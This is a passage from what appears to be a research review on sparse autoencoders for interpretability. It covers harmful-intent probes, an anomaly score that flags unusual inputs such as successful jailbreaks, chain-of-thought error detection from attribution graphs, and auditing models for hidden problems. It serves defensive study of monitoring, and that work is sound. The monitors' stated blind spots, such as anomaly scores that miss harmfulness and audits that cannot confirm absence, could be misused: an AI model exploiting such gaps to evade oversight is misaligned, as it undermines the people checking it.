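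The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few clean latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They suggest several explanations and think a mixture is likely. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may lack some of the relevant directions, or its latents may represent the accidental patterns just as well as the real ones. The result shows that their SAEs were a poor tool for this task, but not which of these problems better training could fix.

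Some detectors make use of an SAE's failures. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) combine the reconstruction error with a count of surprising latents to flag inputs unlike the training data:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the SAE's typical error on its training data and $p_i$ is how often latent $i$ is active on that data, so a rarely active latent raises the score more. In a small language model trained on children's stories without typos, adding a typo to every word of a text raised the number of different active latents by nearly 30%. Suresh and colleagues report that successful jailbreaks also stand out.

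They take the extra latents to mean that the language model infers false concepts from strange inputs. But the SAE had also been trained on clean text, so the extra latents may partly reflect its difficulty with unfamiliar activations. Either way, the score shows that an input is unusual but not whether it is harmful, and a badly typed message could trigger it too.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* extends this approach to circuits. A classifier trained on the structure of attribution graphs could predict which steps in a model's written reasoning were wrong, although the patterns that indicated errors differed between kinds of task. The classifier can work with an incomplete graph as long as correct and incorrect steps differ in the part of the computation that the graph captures.

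### Exploration and audits

Smith and colleagues still found their SAEs useful for checking data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. They looked at the data and saw that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe could have scored well by learning this difference, so they corrected the data before comparing the methods. The linear probe's excellent result therefore comes from data that the SAE helped correct.

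Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discoveries like this one, which didn't require a complete dictionary. Once the latent had drawn attention to the problem, anyone could confirm it by counting question marks. But an SAE may not have been necessary. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns and poor data about as well with simpler methods, such as looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe responds most strongly. Smith and colleagues think such methods would probably have worked for them too.

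The same applies to auditing a model for hidden problems. Smith and colleagues remain optimistic about using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures, where nobody yet knows which concept to probe for. An auditor who finds a suspicious latent can follow it up with new prompts, a probe or a search of the training data, but a failure to find anything can't be checked this way. To report that result responsibly, the auditor would need to estimate how often the same search finds such problems when they are present.
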